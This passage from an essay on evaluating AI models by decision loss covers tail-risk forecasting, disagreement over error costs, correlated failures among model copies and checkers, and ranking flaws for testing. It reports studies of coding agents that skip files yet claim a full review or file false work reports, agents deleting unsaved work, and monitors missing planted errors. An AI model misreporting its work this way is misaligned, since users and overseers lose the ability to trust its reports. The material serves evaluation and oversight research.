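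The extrapolation relies on a pattern from the statistics of extremes. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. When n is large, each tenfold increase in n tends to multiply −ln Q(n) by the same fraction. In this made-up example the fraction is two thirds:

| One prompt in | Elicitation probability above | −ln Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 13.8 |
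| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 9.2 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 6.1 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 4.1 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with prompts that asked how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had a larger average error and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method.

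A factor of ten is a lot when a decision depends on a threshold. If a forecast of 0.03% means the true rate could be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.3%, the company still doesn't know whether its agent's rate is above or below 0.1%.

The forecast also assumes that the test contains the same kinds of prompt as real use. If the test lacks a rare and dangerous kind, the forecast will probably be too low. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on toxic prompts from real users, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested, in one of the worse cases by a factor of about 60.

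They change the model instead of the forecasting method, training it so that its scores on a small set of prompts accurately predict its highest scores on a large set. This reduced the squared forecasting error by factors of 14 to 60 in two simple games, one of which required a model to keep a password secret. The idea is attractive because developers can plan for failures they can predict, but most of the evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks.

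Another approach is to make failures more common and then correct the estimate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful replies more often. They then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to produce a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a failure rate of around 1 in 10,000. The same number of ordinary samples would have a 5% chance of including at least one such failure.

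The main danger, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains, is that the altered model may hardly ever produce some of the original's failures, which makes the estimate very unstable. The method also needs access to the model's weights. It gives a separate estimate for each prompt, and small changes in wording can change that estimate enormously. For Phi-4, rewording a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%.

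Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid the need for weights by estimating the rate of severe behaviour in stages. Suppose 10% of prompts produce a long reply, and 10% of those produce a very long one. Then 1% of all prompts produce a very long reply, and adding stages makes it possible to estimate the rates of much rarer events. They used this method to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long replies. But a program generated the prompts, and the researchers say the results don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use. The rates can help a developer compare models, but an evaluator can't use them to calculate decision loss.

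### When people disagree about the cost ratio

Even an exact failure rate doesn't determine the loss if people disagree about how bad each mistake is. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two screening systems. For every 10,000 patients, system A misses 15 cases and gives 200 false alarms, while system B misses 5 cases and gives 800 false alarms. The hospital's doctors agree that a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit, but some put the loss from a missed case at 10 units, others at 20 and others at 120.

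| System | Loss if a missed case is 10 | If it is 20 | If it is 120 | Average loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | 500 | 2,000 | 950 | 600 |
| B | 850 | 900 | 1,400 | 1,050 | 500 |

*Regret* here means how much more a system loses than the best available system would. Averaging over the range, as Flores and colleagues do with thresholds, favours A. Minimising the worst regret favours B, because B's regret is at most 500 units, while A's can reach 600.

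Averaging requires a weight for each opinion, and the weights need not be equal. Minimising the worst regret needs no weights, but here it depends entirely on the two extreme opinions. If the doctor who said 120 had said 105, minimising the worst regret would have favoured A.

Worst regret can also depend on an option that nobody chooses. Suppose the hospital considers a system C, which misses 20 cases but gives no false alarms. If each missed case counts as a loss of 10 units, C's total loss is 200, so B's worst regret rises to 650. A's stays at 600 and C's is 1,000, so the hospital would switch from B to A.

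Reporting where the ranking changes may be more useful. A is better if a missed case is less than 60 times as bad as a false alarm, and B is better if it is more. The doctors then only have to agree on whether the ratio is above or below 60, not on its exact value.

The result also depends on which loss the evaluator holds fixed. Suppose the doctors instead all assign a loss of 120 units to a missed case but disagree about whether a false alarm's loss is 12, 6 or 1. The ratios of the two losses are still 10, 20 and 120, but A now has both the lower average loss (about 3,070 against 5,670) and the lower worst regret (600 against 6,000).

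A graph of loss against cost ratio can make a model look better than it is. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes that the original cost curves plot a model's loss at each cost ratio with the best possible cutoff. Someone who takes a miscalibrated model's probabilities at face value may lose much more.

### Whose losses count

In the file example, deleting a file that somebody needs loses 1,000 units in total. Suppose the employee using the agent bears only 10 of these and colleagues bear the other 990. Based on the employee's losses alone, the threshold for asking is 1/11, or about 9%. If the true chance that someone needs a file is 1% and the agent's estimate is 0.05%, the employee loses nothing from the error, because both figures are below 9%. When everyone's losses are counted, the decision loss is about 9 units per file.

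The developer faces different losses. It may lose customers if the agent constantly asks questions, but it may bear little of the loss from a missing file unless somebody sues. An evaluator who counted only the developer's losses would therefore tend to favour an agent that asks too rarely.

Whose losses should count is a moral and legal question that can't be settled by scoring. But the colleagues never agreed to the risk and may not know about it, which is a good reason to count their losses in full. An evaluator can also report each group's losses separately, because the total can be low even when a few people lose a lot.

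### When many copies fail together

Suppose 1,000 pharmacies each use a copy of the same model to order a medicine, and each copy has a 1% chance of leaving it off this month's order. If the errors are independent, about ten pharmacies will run out, and it will hardly ever be more than 25. If the copies always make the same error at the same time, there is a 99% chance that no pharmacy runs out and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of pharmacies that run out is ten in both cases.

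Patients can go elsewhere when ten pharmacies run out, but not when every pharmacy does. If each empty pharmacy causes a loss of 1 unit when others have stock and 50 units when none do, the expected loss is 10 units with independent errors and 500 with shared ones. A score that averages over separate decisions doesn't capture this difference. Whether errors are shared also matters when losses multiply, as they did for the overconfident bettor.

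Most real errors are only partly shared. For N copies with an error rate p and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of the number of failures is

N p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For the pharmacies, the standard deviation is about 3 when ρ is 0, 32 when it is 0.1, and 99 when it is 1. Even a weak correlation makes many simultaneous failures much more likely.

Copies of one model don't always make the same mistake, because models usually generate text partly at random. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then simulated majority votes among the programs. Using five programs instead of one raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible with independent errors. When all the programs came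 from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

Those programs all faced the same tests. Copies that deal with different patients or files probably share fewer errors, unless something affects them all, such as a misleading news story. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated this in a market for a single share. When the models had accurate information, having more of them kept the price closer to the share's true value. The researchers then gave every model comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of only language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. But the comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the result may partly show how well they follow instructions.

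### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

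*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

The correlation between models' forecast errors can exaggerate how many mistakes they share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. But if an event with a 10% chance happens, every forecaster who correctly said 10% is off by 90 percentage points in the same direction. Three forecasters who always gave the true probability would have an error correlation of 1.

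Shared judgements can also concentrate harm on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, although each firm still turned away three quarters of applicants. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were necessarily errors.

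### When one model checks another

Developers often use one model to check another's work, and an error that both make goes unnoticed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often this happens. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

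p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model checks another, and each accepts 10% of false claims. Both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 4.2% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found that average correlation for models from the same family, using one method of reading judgements from a model's internal activity. The average for models from different families was 0.26, which would reduce the share of false claims that both accept to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a checker that accepts only 5% of false claims would reduce it to 2.9%.

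In one study, choosing models from different families reduced shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims with one method, but raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A developer who has to choose between a more accurate checker and one from a different family should probably pick the more accurate one.

Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must have accepted the same false claim, because the two claims can't both be true. But if both models accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

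Adding more judges soon stops helping if their errors are correlated. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent.

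Shared errors can also undermine the 3,000 trials. Suppose the company tests its agent on 30 files, 100 times each, and sees no mistakes. If the agent treats a given file the same way every time, the 3,000 trials are only as informative as 30. Those rule out only error rates above about 10%, which is 100 times the limit the company wanted to check.

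## Choosing which flaws to test for first

Few developers can run 3,000 independent trials for every flaw they can think of, so they have to choose which to test first. Decision loss helps because it measures very different flaws, such as a contradiction and an underestimated risk, in the same unit. A developer can also estimate it roughly before running any large test.

### Frequency, flips and losses

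The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the decision: who acts on the system's output, what options they have and what threshold they use.
2. Set a range of costs for each kind of mistake, before seeing any results.
3. Estimate how often the flaw occurs in decisions of this kind.
4. Estimate how often it flips the choice when it does occur.
5. Estimate the mean loss per flip.
6. Multiply the figures from steps 3, 4 and 5, then vary them to see whether the ranking of flaws changes.

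Here is the calculation for two flaws, with made-up figures:

| | Slightly inconsistent probabilities | Understated severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions with the flaw | 60% | 2% |
| Share of those that flip | 0.5% | 40% |
| Mean loss per flip | 1 unit | 50 units |
| Flips per 10,000 decisions | 30 | 80 |
| Loss per 10,000 decisions | 30 units | 4,000 units |

Understating the risks causes about 133 times as much loss as the inconsistency. But the inconsistency is 30 times as common, so an evaluator who counted norm violations would test for it first.

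With 80 flips per 10,000 decisions, the understated risks would rank second only if each flip lost less than 0.375 units on average, which is implausibly little for a severe risk. If all six inputs were wrong by a factor of two, each in the direction that most favours a reversal, the understated risks would still lose about twice as much as the flaw ranked second. If all six were wrong by a factor of three, the order could reverse.

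A fairly small sample would be enough to rank these two flaws. In 1,000 decisions, an evaluator would expect about three flips from the inconsistency and eight from the understated risks. Counts that small are imprecise, but the 95% ranges for the losses per 10,000 decisions would still be far apart, at roughly 6 to 88 units for the inconsistency and 1,700 to 7,900 units for the understated risks. Most of the effort would go into recognising flips, because the evaluator needs a good estimate of the true probability in each case.

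The flaw to test first is the one whose test result could change a company's plans, even if another flaw has a larger expected loss. Suppose the company will delay a release if a flaw loses more than 1,000 units per 10,000 decisions. It can ignore a flaw that is certain to lose less than 100, and it should start repairing one that is certain to lose more than 2,000. It should test a flaw that might lose anything from 200 to 8,000, because the result could determine whether it delays the release.

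Engineers have ranked faults in a similar way since the 1940s. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies their method to an AI system that learns to deceive the people who train it. It rates the severity of this failure as catastrophic, its probability as low but above zero, and the odds of detecting it as extremely low. It concludes that the risk justifies a large investment.

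A common version of the method scores severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores. This is quick, but a ten-point scale can't show that one harm is 1,000 times as bad as another. Estimating the loss from each error avoids this limit and can also account for detection, because when somebody catches an error before acting on it, the only loss is the time spent catching it.

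### What the evidence covers

For real flaws, researchers have rarely measured all three inputs. The table shows what evidence there is for six of them.

| Flaw | How often it occurs | How often it flips a choice | Loss per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence about completed work | Good figures for coding agents | Partial figures, from planted defects | Only follow-up time, for errors users caught |
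| Neglect of rare severe outcomes | A few counts | No figures | No figures |
| Yielding to a user's opinion | Average shifts for several models | Depends on the threshold | No figures |
| Framing effects | Changes in threshold between wordings | Partial figures | No figures |
| Incoherent probabilities | Many figures, often high | Few figures | Little evidence of lasting losses, and only in people |
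| Wrong cost ratios | Figures for exam questions and medical tasks | Figures for exam questions | Exam points only |

Overconfidence about completed work is the flaw with the best evidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex gave their finished work on 100 programming tasks an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% of it succeeded. If an agent gave a 73% estimate for a single piece of work whose true chance was 35%, anyone whose threshold for accepting work fell between those figures would accept work they would otherwise reject.

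*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the consequences. The researchers asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files containing planted defects. All the files would have fitted in each model's working memory, and the researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files.

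| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 42% |
| Skipped files but claimed a full review | 58% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 77% |

The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, so an evaluator who counted only missed defects would rank the honest reports as the worst. But the harm depends on what the reader does next, and someone who learns that a review is incomplete can go back to the skipped files. If readers found nine in ten of the missed defects this way, about 8% of all defects would remain, compared with 58% after a false claim of a full review.

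Across all the runs, agents had 3,420 chances to report a planted defect. In 993 of these (29%), the agent missed the defect and its report didn't disclose that it had skipped files. If a user trusts the report and would have acted on the defect, each of these misses changes the user's decision. But Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough review demanding, so the rate in ordinary work may be lower.

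The loss per flip is harder to find. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found false or unsupported claims in 37% of them. In a separate set of cases, where the user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time.

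The 12.7 minutes come only from errors that users noticed, so it would be a mistake to multiply them by 37% to get a total of about eight hours per 100 reports. An error that nobody notices takes no follow-up time but may do much more harm. That total also leaves out the time users spent reading and thinking.

### Eleven serious failures

*LLM Harms* (2025) points out that some failures are severe but rare while others are mild but common, and recommends tracking incidents as well as overall rates. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide unusually good data for comparing the two kinds of failure. They used a language model to find and classify 16,118 failures in 20,574 real programming sessions.

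About 14,600 of the failures (90.5%) only wasted effort or reduced trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 did damage that was hard to reverse, for example when an agent deleted work the developer hadn't saved to the project's history. Those 11 did more total harm than the 14,600 mild failures only if they were, on average, more than about 1,300 times as bad. If a mild failure wastes five minutes, 1,300 of them waste about 108 hours. A developer can judge whether a typical serious failure would do more harm than that without measuring either exactly.

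The count of 11 is shaky. On a sample of 100 failures, the model's severity labels matched the experts' agreed labels only 64% of the time, and two human experts agreed with each other on 71%. A few dozen mislabelled cases among 16,118 could multiply the number of serious failures. Tang and colleagues also counted only failures that made a developer object, so the count leaves out damage that nobody noticed. Before testing anything new, an evaluator could improve this estimate with little effort by having people recheck every failure that might be serious.

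There is less evidence on whether models neglect severe outcomes. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) examined 1,600 diagnoses that language models made from data such as sensor readings. It reports 20 safety-critical cases in which the model rated a problem as low or medium severity despite highly abnormal data, which could hide a failing part. It also counts 99 "severity mismatches", which it describes the same way, so the rate could be about 1% or 6% of all diagnoses. Neither figure measures the share of truly severe problems that the models understated.

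The paper suggests alerting a person whenever the data are highly abnormal but the model's reported severity is low. When a fix is this easy, a developer may as well make it without measuring the flaw first.

### A partial ranking

The evidence supports some comparisons between flaws, but not a full ranking. For agents that carry out work and report on it, developers should test for overconfidence about completed work before incoherent probabilities. False reports are common, hide defects, and take up users' time. Incoherence is common too, but neither Arkes and colleagues nor Berg and colleagues found much evidence that it harms people. An agent that sets prices or places bets is an exception, because an opponent can exploit its contradictions.

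Wrong cost ratios should also be tested before incoherence if the model chooses the action itself. In the exam experiment by Wang and colleagues, models lost many points because of this flaw. If ordinary software applies the user's threshold to the model's probability, the flaw can't do harm, so the test is unnecessary.

Overconfidence about completed work and wrong cost ratios can't yet be ranked, because nobody knows how many exam points a missed software defect is worth. The evidence also doesn't show where framing effects or yielding to a user's opinion should rank. Researchers have measured how far these move a model's answers or threshold, but the harm depends on the setting.

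The expected loss from neglecting severe outcomes is very uncertain but could be very large, so in a hospital or a power station this flaw belongs among the first to test for, even though the evidence doesn't show that it causes the largest loss.

### The case for measuring calibration everywhere

Two position papers from late 2026 recommend starting from a norm, in both cases calibration. In September, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense proposed that every benchmark result include a calibration score and that reviewers treat a missing score as a fault in the research. In November, Hu, Zhang and colleagues argued that developers should also train models for calibration (*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration*).

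Hu and colleagues' best argument is that developers can't list all the decisions a general-purpose model will inform. A model may advise a nurse, a gardener and a bank in the same minute, and none of them can apply a threshold sensibly unless the model's probabilities are reliable. Hu and colleagues also answer the objection that many users just want one confident answer. A company can hide a reliable probability from these users and still use it to decide, for example, which answers a person should check, but only if the model has one.

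This is a good reason to report something about a model's probabilities, but a single calibration figure isn't enough, because uninformative probabilities can be perfectly calibrated. A proper score would be better, and publishing the model's probability and the outcome for every test question would be better still. A hospital could then pick the questions most like its own cases and calculate the loss at its own threshold. A user who knows only a plausible range of thresholds could use the restricted average that Flores and colleagues recommend.

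The position papers are compatible with this. Hu and colleagues want model providers to make confidence reliable, and the businesses that build on the models to set thresholds according to the costs of errors, abstention and human review. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense accept that standard calibration scores miss some dangerous behaviour, such as actions a model takes very rarely. They also warn that a model's internal probabilities, stated confidence and hedging can all differ, so evaluators have to specify which of them a calibration score measures.

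### Could a harmless error be a warning?

An error that changes no decision today may still matter later. For example, an evaluator who tested the login assistant only at the company that asks for a second password would have dismissed its base-rate neglect and missed the heavy losses at the company that locks accounts.

Hu and colleagues argue more broadly that many failures share one structure because the model represents its own uncertainty badly. Their examples include a model that says 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, and models that state falsehoods confidently or refuse harmless requests. If these failures had a common cause, a quick test for one could help predict the others. But Hu and colleagues present their framework as a way to diagnose failures and don't claim that miscalibration is the only cause. Describing two failures as miscalibration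 doesn't show that a model with one is more likely to have the other.

The evidence on this from real programming sessions is mixed. After a session with at least one failure, the next session on the same project had a 52% chance of another, compared with 34% otherwise. Each type of failure also tended to be followed by more of the same type. (Successive sessions often share a developer and a difficult project, so this doesn't show that the model itself is at fault.) But sessions in which agents broke a developer's explicit rules were less likely than chance to contain faulty code, so testing for one of these would be a poor way to find the other.

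A very common error is a weak sign of a rarer, more serious one. In the made-up example, 6,000 of 10,000 decisions have inconsistent probabilities and 200 have an understated severe risk. Even if all 200 were among the 6,000, only 3.3% of the inconsistent cases would have an understated risk, compared with 2% of all cases. An evaluator who investigated every inconsistency would still have to check 60% of the decisions. Checking only large contradictions, or those where the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of a threshold, might narrow the search much more.

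### Who sets the costs?

A developer who chooses the costs can choose ones that flatter its own model. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, show how much can depend on them. Their benchmark has 15,000 questions, each with its own cost for a wrong answer, L, and a fixed cost for refusing to answer a question that has an answer, C. A right answer earns 1 point. For a question with an answer, a model should therefore respond only if its chance of being right is at least

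(L − C) / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 10 points and an unnecessary refusal loses 2, the model should answer when it is at least 73% sure. If the refusal penalty is 8 instead, it should answer when it is at least 18% sure. Raising the refusal penalty therefore favours models that attempt more questions over cautious ones. The ranking of the 20 models that Lei and colleagues tested changed little for refusal penalties from 0.5 to 4, but a great deal from 16 upwards.

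Deciding how serious each wrong answer is also involves judgements. Language models picked, from four questions at a time, the ones where a failure would have the most and least serious consequences. On a sample of 1,500 questions, their ranking correlated at 0.71 with one based on the choices of 25 people. But if judges always pick one mistake as worse than another, you can't tell from their choices whether it is twice as bad or 1,000 times as bad, so the researchers had to decide how to turn the results into severity scores. They also chose questions so that a model should decline half of them, which rewards caution more than most real uses would.

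Norm-based scores also depend on these value judgements, since accuracy and the Brier score have built-in assumptions about how much each error matters. Users are less likely to notice those assumptions in a standard formula than when somebody has written them down. Developers can also game norms, for example by training a model to answer 50% to everything.

A reasonable safeguard is for someone other than the developer to set the range of weights for each kind of flip before the test, and for the evaluator to publish the weights at which the ranking of flaws changes. Some people will still refuse to weigh a death against any number of delays. For them, the evaluator can report how many flips of each kind a flaw causes, without multiplying by the weights.

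### Testing before the outcomes are known

Norm tests can also give results sooner. Properly testing a model that predicts a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease might require ten years of records. But an evaluator can ask the model today for the patient's five-year and ten-year risks. If the five-year risk is higher, at least one of them must be wrong. For outcomes that take years to appear, checks like this may be the only early evidence from the model's predictions for current patients.

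The advantage is smaller for calibration, which requires outcomes, and for decisions whose outcomes an evaluator can set in advance. Smyth and colleagues planted the software defects themselves, so they didn't have to wait for failures. Historical cases can serve the same purpose if they weren't in the model's training data.

A good norm score can also hide a problem. In the study by Atwell and colleagues, yielding to a user sometimes happened to bring a model closer to Bayes' rule. An evaluator who looked only at the distance from Bayes' rule would have counted this as an improvement, even though the model would make a different error with a user who held the opposite opinion.

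### Screening with norms and ranking by loss

The most practical approach is to check every new model with norm tests that are easy to run, and then use decision tests to rank the problems found. In the agents' file reviews, for example, a program can compare an agent's report with the record of which files it opened. This check doesn't require knowing whether the agent missed anything. The planted defects then show how much the skipped files matter.

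Norm tests can also show where an error comes from. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 play 150 hands of poker and state its chance of winning, the odds on offer, the rule for using them and its decision. About 38% of its errors came from a poor estimate of its chance of winning. In another 33%, the estimate was plausible and the rule was right, but the decision didn't follow from them. The remaining 29% were close to the threshold, where a wrong choice loses little. For a second model, decisions that didn't follow from the stated rule caused only 8% of its errors. A developer would need to fix each model differently, and could leave the borderline errors until last.

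A screen can miss serious flaws, so the evaluator also has to review some of the decisions that pass it. Suppose a quick test flags 500 of the 10,000 decisions in the made-up example, including 150 of the 200 understated risks. Reviewers then have 500 cases to examine instead of 10,000, but the 50 understated risks that the test missed would still lose 1,000 units, over 30 times as much as all the inconsistent probabilities. A random sample of 300 decisions that passed would have about a 20% chance of including none of the 50, and a sample of 600 would have about a 4% chance.

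*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. The researchers monitored an AI system that processed synthetic audit documents, and used fixed rules to sort the resulting alerts by severity. The rules sent 10,210 alerts to automatic tracking and only 243 to people, which would save reviewers a lot of work. But the researchers had planted errors in some of the documents, and the monitors couldn't distinguish these documents from clean ones. The researchers attribute this to faults in how the system's parts fitted together, which hid the effect of the planted errors. Because the rules only sorted existing alerts, they couldn't bring an error to reviewers' attention if it hadn't raised an alert.

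Developers should therefore run decision tests for the most severe failures even when a model passes every norm test. They should repeat the decision tests after a repair, because a model that gives better probabilities may also start using a different threshold.
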